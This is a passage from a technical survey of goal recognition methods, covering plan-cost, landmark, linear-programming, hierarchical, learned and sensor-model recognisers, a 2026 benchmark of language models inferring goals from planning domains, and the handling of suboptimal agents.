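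If the recogniser sees the whole plan and no candidate goal is part of another, the true goal always gets the highest completion score, possibly tied with others. The second condition is needed because, if one candidate town is on the road to another, an agent driving to the farther town completes the nearer goal first.

A goal's completion score never falls as more observations arrive. Pointless actions therefore don't lower the score, which makes the method tolerant of inefficiency and false observations. But a goal also keeps its score if the agent abandons it halfway. The scores aren't probabilities and don't account for priors.

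Landmarks can also speed up slower methods by eliminating unlikely goals before the planner starts. Pereira and colleagues found that this made both of Ramírez and Geffner's methods much faster, but it sometimes eliminated the true goal.

### Linear programming

Landmarks are scarce when there are many ways to reach a goal. On an open grid, for instance, there may be no square between the start and the destination that every route crosses. *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues, 2020) returns to comparing plan costs but estimates them with linear programming. Linear programming finds the values that minimise a weighted sum while satisfying linear constraints, which standard software can do quickly.

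The program has a variable Yₐ for each action a, which stands for the number of times a plan uses that action. It minimises the total cost,

sum over all actions a of Yₐ · cost(a),

subject to constraints that every valid plan satisfies. One kind of constraint keeps the counts in balance. In the rooms example, an agent has to leave each room as many times as it enters it, except for the starting room and the destination. Another kind comes from landmarks. If a plan must include at least one of a certain set of actions, their counts must add up to at least 1.

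Every real plan satisfies these constraints, so the minimum is a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest plan. It can fall below that cost because the program leaves out the order of the actions and allows fractional counts. For the same reasons, the counts may not form a workable plan.

To include the observations, Meneguzzi and colleagues add the constraint Yₐ ≥ kₐ for each observed action a, where kₐ is the number of times the observer saw it. The minimum is now a lower bound on the cost of any plan for the goal that contains all the observed actions. The recogniser solves the program for each goal with and without these constraints and picks the goal with the smallest difference between the two minimums. This difference is an estimate of c(G, O) − c(G) that doesn't require finding a plan.

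In their example, two goals are each three steps from the start, and the agent takes a roundabout seven-step route to the first. Without the observations, the lower bound is 3 for both goals. With them, the bounds are 7 and 9, so the differences are 4 and 6, and the recogniser picks the first goal because its difference is smaller.

The bounds also help the recogniser judge how much of the plan is missing from its record. If the cheapest plan that fits has at least seven actions and the recogniser has seen only one, it should be less confident than if it had seen four. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore multiply the smallest difference by

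U = 1 + (smallest bound with observations − number of observations) / (smallest bound with observations)

and return every goal whose difference is no larger than the result. With one observation the cut-off is 4 × (1 + 6/7) ≈ 7.4, so the recogniser returns both goals. With four it is 4 × (1 + 3/7) ≈ 5.7, and only the first goal remains. Pereira and colleagues' method needs somebody to choose this tolerance by hand.

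Meneguzzi and colleagues also prove that, when the record is complete, the true goal is always among those with the lowest bound, even if the agent's plan was inefficient. Suppose every action costs 1 and the agent took k actions. No goal can have a bound below k, because the constraints require all k actions to be counted. The true goal's bound is exactly k, because the agent's plan satisfies every constraint. The proof applies to ranking goals by the bound itself, not by the difference between the two bounds.

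The main information lost is the order of the observations. Seeing the agent move from A to B and later from F to G gives the same constraints as seeing those two moves in the opposite order. The balance constraints also don't require the observed moves to connect with the rest of the route. A separate loop from F to G and back satisfies them at a cost of 2, however far away F is.

This looseness may be an advantage when the record contains errors. Meneguzzi and colleagues ran tests in which every record included at least two actions the agent hadn't taken. Their method had the highest accuracy and lowest spread overall, ahead of landmarks and the 2009 approximation. A false action probably does less damage when the recogniser doesn't have to fit it into a coherent plan at a particular point. On records without errors, the method was about as accurate as landmarks or better in nearly every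 domain, but much slower.

### Recognising a goal while the agent is still acting

In 2017, Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, introduced a formula for agents moving around a map that needs only the starting point and the current location. They begin with the simpler difference c(G, O) − c(G). The cheapest route to G through the observed locations o₁, …, oₘ has three parts:

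c(G, O) = c(s, o₁) + c(o₁, …, oₘ) + c(oₘ, G),

where s is the starting point. The first two terms are the same for every goal, so they have no effect on the ranking. If n is the agent's current location, the recogniser can rank the goals by

c(n, G) − c(s, G).

This is the agent's remaining distance to the goal minus the goal's distance from the start. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, goal L is 11 steps from the start and goal R is 8. If the agent is now 4 steps from L and 7 from R, the formula gives 4 − 11 = −7 for L and 7 − 8 = −1 for R, so L ranks first because its value is lower. The formula doesn't depend on the agent's path, so the recogniser can compute the ranking for every location in advance and look it up when an agent appears.

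Masters and Sardina also derive a distance within which a goal must rank first. With two goals G and G′, it is

r = [c(G, G′) + c(s, G) − c(s, G′)] / 2.

For L this is (9 + 11 − 8) / 2 = 6 steps, and for R it is (9 + 8 − 11) / 2 = 3. With more than two goals, the smallest such distance applies. Airport security staff could use this to watch only the area around a particular gate instead of following a passenger through the whole terminal.

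The current-state formula ranks goals as the 2010 method does, except when the observations fit optimal routes to several goals and at least one of those goals has no other optimal route. The formula then gives a tie where the 2010 method may not. In tests on maps from computer games and layouts of connected rooms, it always ranked the 2010 method's top goal first or joint first. In the room layouts it took about 3 seconds per problem, while the 2010 method averaged from 58 seconds to more than the three-minute limit, depending on the test.

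Subtracting the same amount from every cost difference Δ preserves the order but changes the probabilities, because the likelihood 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ)) isn't linear. If all the differences become large negative numbers, all the likelihoods approach 1 and the goals look almost equally probable. In these tests, the true goal's probability differed from the 2010 figure by an average of 0.14 to 0.49, depending on the type of map and the route. Adding a large constant to every difference removed most of the discrepancy.

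The formula also requires the latest observation to include everything about the current state that matters for reaching any of the goals, which is true of maps but not of most other domains. Masters and Sardina give the example of a car that sets out with 10 litres of petrol. One destination requires 8 litres and the other requires 12, so a driver going to the second would have stopped at a petrol station on the way. The cost of reaching the car's current location now depends on the goal and no longer cancels out. If the observer can also read the fuel gauge, the formula works again. Similarly, somebody who arrives at an airport may be going on holiday or planning an attack, and a recogniser that uses only the latest observation would ignore the fact that they had loaded a gun beforehand.

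Kaminka, Vered and Agmon (2018), in *Plan Recognition in Continuous Domains*, keep the earlier observations but replace the difference with a ratio:

score(G) = c(G) / c(G, O).

The score is 1 if the observations fit an optimal plan and falls towards 0 as the detour grows. In Meneguzzi and colleagues' example, the goals would score 3/7 and 3/9, so the order is the same. Kaminka and colleagues wanted a method for robots and other agents that move through continuous space instead of from square to square. The 2010 method fails there because an agent can avoid an observed point by passing very slightly to one side of it, so the shortest route that avoids the observations is practically as short as the shortest route that includes them.

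The ratio also suits live recognition. The cost c(G) never changes, and the recogniser can add the length of the path so far to the lowest-cost route from the current position, so each new observation requires solving only one new planning problem per goal. Kaminka and colleagues reran Ramírez and Geffner's 450 benchmark problems and got a different result in only two, both variants of the same problem. The 2010 method ranked the true goal alone in first place, whereas the ratio tied it with two others. However, the ratio penalises a detour of a given length more heavily for a nearby goal than for a distant one, which matters when the agent wanders.

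The recogniser's accuracy depends on the planner. In a simulated three-dimensional building with 10 goals and one second per planning problem, it ranked the true goal first about a third of the time with two planners that favour short paths, and about 21% of the time with two that accept any path they find. In another test, one robot had to work out where another was heading on a simulated football field. For every combination of starting point and goal, the continuous version did better than one that divided the field into a grid so that it could use an ordinary planner.

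### Language models

All the methods so far compute something from the domain model. In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested whether a language model could pick the goal just by reading the domain model. "Zero-shot" means the researchers gave the language model no worked examples or extra training. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language model had to score every goal, with scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its reasoning.

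The researchers chose four domains, two of which, block words and campus, came from earlier experiments. The other two were Driverlog, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, and Dock-Worker Robots, in which cranes and robots move containers in plans of about 50 actions. There were 429 problems at each level of observation up to 70% and 163 with complete observations. For comparison, they ran Pereira and colleagues' landmark method on the same problems.

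| Recogniser | Accuracy: 10% of actions observed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Spread: 10% / 100% | Precision: 10% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% | 1.3 / 1.2 | 39.4% / 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.6% | 96.9% | 4.9 / 1.3 | 27.6% / 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 4.6 / 1.3 | 14.9% / 66.3% |
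| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% | 4.1 / 1.8 | 16.4% / 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.0% / 23.9% |

A recogniser can raise its accuracy by returning more goals, since the true goal only has to be one of them. With 10% of the actions observed, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had much higher accuracy than the landmark method, but it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned. The landmark method's precision was 39.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B's was 27.6%.

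The campus domain shows the effect most clearly. It has only two candidate goals, and GPT-4o was 100% accurate after seeing a tenth of the actions because it returned both goals nearly every time. Its precision was 53%, about the same as choosing one of the two at random. Spread also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy fell when the share of actions observed rose from 10% to 30%. The average number of goals it returned dropped from 4.6 to 2.0, while its precision rose.

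With complete records, GPT-OSS-20B was within two percentage points of the landmark method's accuracy and had better precision. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. The researchers conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals were likely and did not use further evidence. Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, often returned nothing, so its average spread is below 1.

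The explanations contained many errors. In one problem, GPT-4o wrote that none of the goals involved a certain block when several did. In another, it identified a block as important but ignored it in the scores. GPT-5.4 sometimes reasoned well, for example working out that two of the observed actions together put block P on block A, but in a different problem it got the final stack of ten blocks wrong despite having the complete plan. GPT-OSS-20B usually worked out which facts held after the observed actions and compared them with each goal, which led it to mistake a halfway point for the finished result. The models were also less reliable with goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first one.

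The prompt may have lowered the scores because it didn't mention that actions could be missing from the record. Some models detected that the observed actions couldn't directly follow one another, but handled this inconsistently. GPT-OSS-20B ignored the problem in one case and gave every goal the same score in another, while Qwen sometimes labelled the sequence impossible and stopped.

The prompt also required the scores before the explanation, so the explanations justify scores already given and may not reveal how a model arrived at them. This order probably put GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. They produced only about 900 and 1,200 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) per problem, and the answer itself would have taken up most of those. GPT-OSS-20B produced between 6,800 and 11,200, so it had far more room to reason before giving its scores. Length alone wasn't enough, though,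 since Qwen produced even more.

The landmark method took about 3 seconds per problem, GPT-4o about 10, GPT-5.4 about 16 and GPT-OSS-20B about 100 to 135 on the researchers' own hardware. A language model also isn't guaranteed to rank the true goal first when the record is complete. The researchers didn't test the language models on domains with unfamiliar names for the objects and actions, which sharply reduce such models' performance at planning. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, but much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

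### Benchmarks with one plan per goal

Most tests of recognisers that use landmarks, linear programming or language models draw on the same family of benchmark problems, in which a planner generated the agent's behaviour. Planners that search in similar ways tend to produce similar plans, so a recogniser may do well on those plans and badly on equally good ones that such planners would not have found.

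In February 2026, *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* tested the landmark method on five plans per goal. The researchers generated the plans with the SymK planner and randomly deleted actions to create partial records. Their measure, the Version Coverage Score, is the fraction of the five versions in which the recogniser identifies the goal. In one block-stacking problem with half the actions observed, the landmark method succeeded in only one of the five versions.

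The results depend heavily on how many versions the recogniser has to get right. If one out of five is enough, the share of returned goals that are correct is 57% with a tenth of the actions observed and 90% with half. If it has to get all five right, the figures fall to 13% and 54%. (The researchers also report accuracies of 76% to 99% under these two standards, but they count every wrong goal that the recogniser rejects as a success, so these can't be compared with the accuracies in the table above.)

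With complete records, the share is 95% if one version is enough and 93% if all five are necessary. This is the only condition in which the versions differ only in the plan, and the choice of plan made very little difference. In the partial records, each version is also missing different actions, which could account for much of the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to planner bias, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The results are still good reason to distrust a recogniser's score on a single short record, since another record of an agent with the same goal could easily have led to a different answer.

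## Recognition when the model is hierarchical, incomplete or learned

The planning-based recognisers described so far need a domain model that lists every action correctly, and they define a goal as a set of facts that should be true at the end. Some purposes don't fit this definition. A guard on patrol may walk from room A through F and G back to A, which leaves every fact as it was. The optimal plan for being in A is to do nothing, so a classical recogniser treats the patrol as unnecessary. A modeller can avoid this problem by inventing facts such as "the guard has inspected F", but a hierarchical model can describe the patrol directly as a task.

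### Hierarchical task networks

A hierarchical task network, or HTN, is a set of tasks with constraints on their order. Some tasks are ordinary actions. Others, such as making soup, are compound, and the agent must break them down into smaller tasks to carry them out. A method specifies one way to do this, such as making soup by picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking it. A planner applies methods until only actions remain, and the agent must be able to take these actions in order from the initial state. Unlike a classical planner, an HTN planner can't add an action that no method includes.

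This is similar to Kautz's plan library, except that actions keep their preconditions and effects and methods can refer to themselves. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that has to move from A to C. It can either drive there directly or move to an intermediate place B and then drive from B to C. The second method contains another "move" task, so the two methods cover routes of any length.

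In a hierarchical model, the candidate goals are tasks at the top of the hierarchy. One candidate might be "make pasta" and another "make pasta and make sauce", with the steps of the two tasks in any workable order. Höller and colleagues convert recognition into a single planning problem by adding a task above all the candidates, with one method for each. The planner then chooses a goal when it chooses the first method.

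They then force the plan to include the observations with markers and copies of the observed actions, much as Ramírez and Geffner did in 2009, and add a dummy action at the end of the plan that requires the last marker. This would be enough in a classical model, but an HTN planner would never use the copies, because no method contains them. Höller and colleagues replace every action in every method with a compound task that the planner can break down into either the original action or, if the observer saw that action, its copy. If the observer misses nothing, the original actions also require the last marker, so the planner can only use them after all the observations.

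The planner runs once and returns both a goal and a complete plan, including steps the agent has yet to take. However, it returns only one explanation, usually one with a short plan, and does not show how much better that explanation is than the alternatives.

Höller and colleagues tested the method on 100 problems in each of two domains. The Monroe domain covers disaster response and has ten types of task, such as clearing a road or restoring power, with nearly 2,000 specific goals in the full set of plans. The kitchen domain has more than 1,000 combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts. The planner solved 84% of the Monroe problems and 99% of the kitchen problems. With a fifth of the observations deleted at random, it solved 61% and 85%. Their reported recognition rates cover only the problems that the planner solved.

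A hierarchical model lets a recogniser infer which task an agent is performing, but the observed actions may not determine all the task's details. In the Monroe domain, the recogniser usually identified the type of task early but often got the details wrong. Höller and colleagues traced many of these errors to one task, providing temporary heat to a person. Its method is to generate electricity at the person's location and turn on the heat there, and the person is not a parameter of either step. If two people are at that location, no recogniser can work out from the actions which of them the agent is helping.

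### Probabilities for tasks

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* replaces the single answer with a posterior. It models the record as the result of three random steps:

1. The agent breaks its goal G down into a set of actions N, and is more likely to use methods with a lower cost.
2. It puts these actions into a workable order π. At each point, it picks at random among the actions it could take next.
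3. The observer sees some or all of the actions that the agent has taken so far.

The probability of all three together is

P(N|G) · P(π|N) · P(O|π).

The researchers divide the joint probability of the observations and the most probable execution that fits them by the probability of the most probable execution overall, which avoids summing over every possible N and π. They find the two executions by running an HTN planner with and without the observations. The planner minimises cost, so it may not find the most probable executions.

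The division matters when a goal has a better plan that the agent evidently didn't follow. Suppose goal 1 has two plans, with costs of 5 and 7, and goal 2 has one plan, with a cost of 8. The observations fit the 7-cost and 8-cost plans. Höller and colleagues' recogniser would tend to choose goal 1 because 7 is less than 8. But an agent with goal 1 would probably have used the 5-cost plan, while an agent with goal 2 had no alternative, so the new framework can rank goal 2 higher.

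The third step must also account for the observer not knowing how far the agent has got. In the experiments, every stopping point was equally likely. A main dish that takes 9 actions has 10 stopping points, including the one before the first action, and a main dish with dessert that takes 19 actions has 20. If the observer misses nothing and the record fits the most probable execution of both, the likelihoods are 1/10 and 1/20. The main dish alone is therefore twice as probable, even though every action so far belongs to both plans.

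Running the planner twice for each of more than 1,000 goals would take too long, so the method runs it once, records the goal it chooses, removes that goal and repeats until it has five. It then calculates probabilities for only these five. The table shows how often each method was right in the kitchen domain when the observer saw every action up to a certain point.

| Share of plan observed | Höller and colleagues' single answer | New framework: first choice | New framework: top three |
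|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

The new framework was better early on, but once the observer had seen 60% of the plan, its first choice was worse than the older method's. At that stage it did better only when it was allowed three answers. A simpler version that used only the difference in plan cost did about as well as the older method throughout. The researchers suggest that cost was a better guide because the benchmark plans were cost-optimal, although Höller and colleagues generated their kitchen plans with a planner that doesn't guarantee cost-optimal plans. The new framework took an average of 24 seconds per problem, compared with 5 for the older method.

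### Actions outside the methods

A hierarchy also restricts what the recogniser can explain. In one kitchen problem, the cook is making spaghetti carbonara, and Höller and colleagues' recogniser identifies this correctly. The paper on the 2026 framework reports that when a single stray action, pouring milk into a second pan, was added to the record, the recogniser's answer became carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the added action instead put spaghetti in a third pan, the recogniser found no explanation.

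Both errors follow from the rule that every action must come from a method. The first is arguably worse, because the recogniser returns a plausible answer that includes a goal the agent doesn't have. A clumsy agent, or one that knows a technique the modeller left out, could cause the same error.

In theory, the 2026 framework can solve this problem by letting the planner insert extra actions that belong to no method, with a penalty for each. Each stray action then lowers the true goal's likelihood without reducing it to zero. The researchers had no planner that could do this, so they have not tested how well it works.

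### Incomplete models

The modeller may also be unsure what an action requires or does. For example, lighting a gas burner may or may not require pressing a spark button. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) lets the modeller mark preconditions and effects as "possible". Each of these may or may not hold, so K of them give 2ᴷ possible complete models. The block-stacking tests with the most uncertainty averaged about 3 million such models.

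Pereira and Meneguzzi avoid checking every possible completion of the model by making optimistic assumptions. They ignore possible preconditions and assume that an action adds every fact it might add and deletes none of the facts it might delete. They then look for landmarks, which are definite if they come from an effect the modeller is sure about and possible if they come from one marked as uncertain. This initial search misses some landmarks, called overlooked landmarks. To find them, the recogniser takes each fact involved in an observed action and checks whether the goal would be unreachable without it.

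The simplest score for a goal is the fraction of its landmarks, of all three kinds, that the agent has reached. In an example from Pereira, the agent has reached three of the four landmarks for one goal and two of the three for another. The scores are 0.75 and 0.67, so the first goal ranks higher.

To measure the effect of uncertainty, Pereira took complete models from 15 domains, marked between 20% and 80% of their preconditions and effects as only possible, and added some false ones. The table compares the method with a landmark recogniser that ignores the uncertain entries. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds the true goal and returns fewer wrong ones.

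| Share of model uncertain | Using uncertain entries: F1 | Goals returned | Ignoring them: F1 | Goals returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 2.0 | 0.34 | 4.9 |

Accuracy held up surprisingly well. The overlooked landmarks seem to account for most of this, since they gave an F1 of 0.63 to 0.71 on their own. Leaving out the possible landmarks lowered F1 by no more than 0.01.

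The 2018 paper reports accuracy and spread instead of F1. In the package delivery domain with 30% of the actions observed, accuracy rose from 66% to 89% as the uncertain share of the model increased from 20% to 80%. But the recogniser also returned twice as many goals, because it had fewer reliable landmarks to tell them apart.

### An efficient agent that looks wasteful

Marking an entry as uncertain only helps if the modeller knows the action exists. Suppose an agent enters a building and is heading for either the roof or the canteen. The roof is four flights of stairs from the entrance. The canteen is two moves away, through either the back hall or a courtyard. A lift also goes from the back hall straight to the roof, but the modeller doesn't know about it. Every action costs 1.

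The agent is going to the roof, so it walks into the back hall to take the lift. In the recogniser's model, the cheapest way to reach the roof after entering the hall is to go back to the entrance and climb the stairs, for a total of 6. Without entering the hall, the cost is 4. The canteen costs 2 either way. Using the 2010 formula with β = 1 and equal priors, the results with and without the lift in the model are

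| | Cost difference for roof | Likelihood of roof | Likelihood of canteen | Posterior of roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift missing | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Lift included | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The agent took the shortest route, but the recogniser treats it as a detour and favours the wrong goal, the canteen, by about four to one. The next observation, "take the lift", matches no action in the model. If the recogniser discards that observation, it still favours the canteen when the agent is already on the roof. The same error would occur if a model of an AI agent left out one of its tools. An observation that matches no action is therefore a reason to check the model before drawing conclusions about the agent.

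### Unreliable observations

The observations may also be unreliable, because a sensor can miss an action, report one that never happened, or give a reading that several different actions could have produced. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea's 2016 method tolerates both missing and false observations. It takes facts as observations, so the recogniser doesn't have to identify which action made a fact true.

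*Observation Decoding with Sensor Models* (Aineto, Jimenez and Onaindia, 2020) goes further by modelling the probability of each possible sensor reading in each state, including no reading. The model can therefore represent a sensor that sometimes reports the wrong location, or one that works only in some rooms. A single observation can also combine several readings, whereas Sohrabi and colleagues' method allows only one fact per observation.

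The main example is an agent on a 5-by-5 grid under an overhead camera. The camera locates the agent 90% of the time on open squares and never on covered ones. It detects the agent at the start, then one square north, then three squares north of that. The shortest route is four moves due north, all on open squares. Another route takes six moves, four of them through covered squares.

If the agent picks each of the four directions with probability 0.25, a move to an open square where the camera sees it has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. A move to an open square where the camera misses it has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. A move to a covered square has probability 0.25, because the camera is certain to see nothing. The two routes then have these probabilities:

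- short route: 0.225² × 0.025² ≈ 0.00003;
- long route: 0.225² × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.00020.

The long route is about six times as probable despite its two extra moves, because if the agent had gone straight up, the camera would have had to miss it twice in the open.

Aineto and colleagues assign each move and each reading a cost equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a planner that minimises total cost finds the most probable route. The recogniser can compare goals by treating each candidate as the final observation and repeating the calculation.

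Aineto and colleagues tested how well this reconstructs the agent's actions, using 50 runs in each of four domains. Their error measure is 0 if the reconstructed and real plans contain the same actions and 1 if they share none. When the sensors always detected some things and never detected others, the error was between 0 and 0.03 with the sensor model and between 0.18 and 0.58 without it. The gap was much smaller when the sensors detected some things 60% of the time and others 40%, because a missing observation is most informative when the observer knows that the sensor would have detected the action. In a network intrusion domain, for example, the errors were 0.13 and 0.14.

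These results are a best case because the recogniser used the same sensor model that generated the observations. A wrong sensor model could make the results worse, for instance if the recogniser took a gap caused by a broken camera as evidence that the agent was in a covered area. The tests also measured plan reconstruction rather than goal recognition.

### Learned policies instead of written actions

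It is hard to write a model of a robot arm because its movements don't divide neatly into actions with a few preconditions. Pereira instead used neural networks to learn how actions change the state, then planned with the learned model. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) presents DRACO, a system that replaces planning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward.

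For each candidate goal, DRACO trains a policy in a simulator, with a penalty based on the agent's distance from the goal. The policy is a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each state. DRACO compares the observed agent's actions with those of each policy. One of its measures is the number of standard deviations between the observed action and the policy's average action, averaged over all the observations. Suppose a robot arm moves 1 cm. If the policy for a red target moves the arm 3 cm on average and the policy for a blue target moves it 1.5 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm, these distances are 2 and 0.5. DRACO weights each goal by exp(−distance), so with equal priors the blue target has a probability of 0.82.

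DRACO needs a simulator and many training episodes, but no recordings of the observed agent. Nageris and colleagues used 100,000 episodes to train the policies in a small grid world. Training took about 14 minutes on average. Recognition then took 0.12 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for Ramírez and Geffner's method. On the robot arm, adding unhelpful actions to 10% or 20% of the states barely affected DRACO's results.

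The comparison with Ramírez and Geffner's method is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. With 10% of the actions observed, DRACO had an F1 of 1.0 on a layout with two goals, against 0.67 for the planning method, but only 0.60 against 0.87 on a layout with lava to avoid. The planning method scored lower on the two-goal layout because it always returned both goals as equally likely. This may have been the right answer, since an optimal agent there can take six of its nine steps before its goal becomes clear. If the observed steps suited both goals equally well, DRACO must have used some other clue, such as which of several equally short routes a trained agent tends to take. The observed agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, though with a different algorithm, so this clue might not be available with other kinds of agent.

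DRACO has to train a new policy for every new goal. Shamir and Mirsky, in *GRAML*, avoid this by learning how to compare behaviour instead. GRAML first trains agents on a set of practice goals and records what they do. It then trains a neural network on pairs of these recordings, each with a label for whether the two agents had the same goal. The network converts a recording into a list of numbers, v, and the similarity of two recordings is

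exp(−sum over i of |v₁[i] − v₂[i]|).

Training pushes this similarity score towards 1 for pairs of recordings with the same goal and towards 0 for other pairs. To add a new goal, GRAML needs only one example of an agent pursuing it, which can come from an expert, a planner or a policy that GRAML has already trained. It picks the goal whose examples are most similar to the observed behaviour.

In a simulated car park, DRACO took ten hours to learn five new goals, whereas GRAML took 36 seconds. With complete records, GRAML identified the goal 89% of the time in the car park, compared with 71% for a faster version of DRACO that uses one policy for all goals. In the other three environments, GRAML was three to eight percentage points less accurate than the alternatives. Its accuracy rose with the number of practice goals and fell with the number of candidate goals. Shamir and Mirsky warn that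 it may fail to recognise goals unlike any it practised on.

Learned recognisers also make errors harder to trace. In the lift example, somebody who doubts the result can look at the two plans behind the cost difference. One of them goes into the back hall and straight out again, which should make them ask what else is in the hall. A simulator without the lift would cause the same mistake in DRACO, which would learn a policy that climbs the stairs to the roof. But DRACO's output would show only that the agent's movements were far from that policy, which could equally mean that the agent has another goal or that the policy needs more training. GRAML can at least show which example was most similar, but not why the network rated it as similar. To correct either system, somebody would first have to suspect that a lift exists, then add it to the simulator and repeat at least some of the training.

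## Agents that act suboptimally

The agent in the lift example was efficient and only looked wasteful because the recogniser's model was incomplete, but many agents do waste effort. All recognisers that compare plan costs assume that an agent is more likely to follow a lower-cost plan than a higher-cost one, and this assumption can fail for at least four reasons. Suppose a woman leaves home to buy milk and an observer tries to work out where she is going.

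- She may make a random error, such as taking a wrong turning and having to walk back.
- She may not plan far enough ahead. For example, she may reach the shop before realising that her purse is at home.
- She may have a systematic bias, such as always choosing the street that points most directly at the shop, even when it leads to a longer route.
- She may have costs that the observer doesn't know about. If a dog on the main road frightens her, a longer route through the back streets is efficient by her own standards.

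The 2010 likelihood, 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ)), represents all of these kinds of suboptimality with a single rationality parameter, β, which doesn't show how or why the agent departs from low-cost plans. A single parameter is best suited to random error, and even then the formula gives some odd results.

### Wasted effort that raises confidence

An observer who doesn't know the goal has no obvious way to tell how much effort the agent is wasting. Peeling potatoes is efficient if the agent wants boiled potatoes and wasteful if it wants fried eggs. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, get round this by comparing observation sequences across all the candidate goals. A sequence O′ is strictly less rational than another sequence O if

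c(G, O′) > c(G, O) for every candidate goal G.

O′ has a higher cost for every candidate goal. If the candidates are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, heating the oven makes a sequence strictly less rational because none of these dishes needs an oven. Getting out a frying pan, peeling potatoes and opening a can of soup all in one sequence has the same effect, because some of these actions are unnecessary whichever dish the agent is making.

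If the extra cost is also the same for every goal, O′ is uniformly less rational than O. This happens when an agent walks in a circle back to where it started, or zigzags without favouring any of the goals. Such behaviour gives no new evidence about which goal the agent has, but it suggests that the agent doesn't care much about cost, so a recogniser should become less confident.

Under the 2010 formula, the probability of a goal can rise while the agent acts suboptimally. In Masters and Sardina's example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid has three possible goals with equal priors. The agent follows an optimal route towards goal 1 as far as a point v, then repeatedly walks in a loop back to v. With β = 1, the posterior of goal 1 is 0.969 when the agent first reaches v and 0.984 after one loop. With β = 0.1, it rises from 0.42 to 0.48 by the agent's tenth visit to v.

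The cause is the 1 in the formula's denominator. The published figures correspond to cost differences of 0 for goal 1, 4.14 for goal 2 and 8.83 for goal 3 on the first visit. With β = 1, the likelihoods of the first two goals are

- for goal 1, 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 0.5;
- for goal 2, 1 / (1 + exp(4.14)) ≈ 0.0157.

Goal 1 is therefore about 32 times as probable as goal 2. Without the 1, the two values would be 1 and 0.0159, and goal 1 would be about 63 times as probable. The 1 halves the leading goal's likelihood but hardly changes the others. Each loop adds the same amount to every cost difference, about 18 in this example. Because exp(18) is so large, adding 1 to it makes practically no difference, and goal 1 gets its full 63-to-1 advantage. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal's posterior rises whenever the agent's behaviour becomes uniformly less rational, even if it wastes very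 little.

Removing the 1 leaves a weight of exp(−β·Δ) for each goal. This fixes the inconsistency but doesn't lower confidence. Each loop multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels out when the recogniser converts them to probabilities, so goal 1 stays at 0.984 however long the agent circles. The formula measures only how well each goal explains the record relative to the others, so its output doesn't show when all of them explain it badly.

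If an agent zigzags, the probabilities assigned to its goals can also change sharply. In another of Masters and Sardina's examples, the 2010 formula with β = 1 gives goal 3 a posterior of 0.98 at one point and goal 1 a posterior of more than 0.99 about six steps later.

Kaminka and colleagues' ratio, c(G) / c(G, O), has a different problem. The more effort the agent wastes, the more the ratio favours the goal with the highest cost from the start. Suppose two goals cost 12 and 6, and the agent wastes 30 units before making any progress towards either. The scores are 12/42 ≈ 0.29 and 6/36 ≈ 0.17, so the more distant goal gets 63% of the probability without any evidence favouring it.

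### Letting the agent's behaviour set β

The ratio does contain useful information, because all the scores fall when an agent wastes effort. Masters and Sardina therefore use the highest score as a rationality measure:

RM = the largest value of c(G) / c(G, O) among the candidate goals.

RM is 1 if the observations fit an optimal plan for at least one goal, and it approaches 0 as they become more wasteful for every goal. Masters and Sardina then use RM to set β, which the designer would otherwise have to choose:

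β = RM^γ, and P(G|O) is proportional to P(G)·exp(−β·Δ).

The positive constant γ controls how quickly confidence falls. Masters and Sardina set it to 2 in their examples. After the first loop, RM is about 0.41, so β is 0.41², or about 0.165. Relative to goal 1, goal 2 now has weight exp(−0.165 × 4.14) ≈ 0.51 and goal 3 has weight exp(−0.165 × 8.83) ≈ 0.23. The posterior of goal 1 is 1 / (1 + 0.51 + 0.23) ≈ 0.575.

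The table shows the posterior of goal 1 as the agent keeps returning to v.

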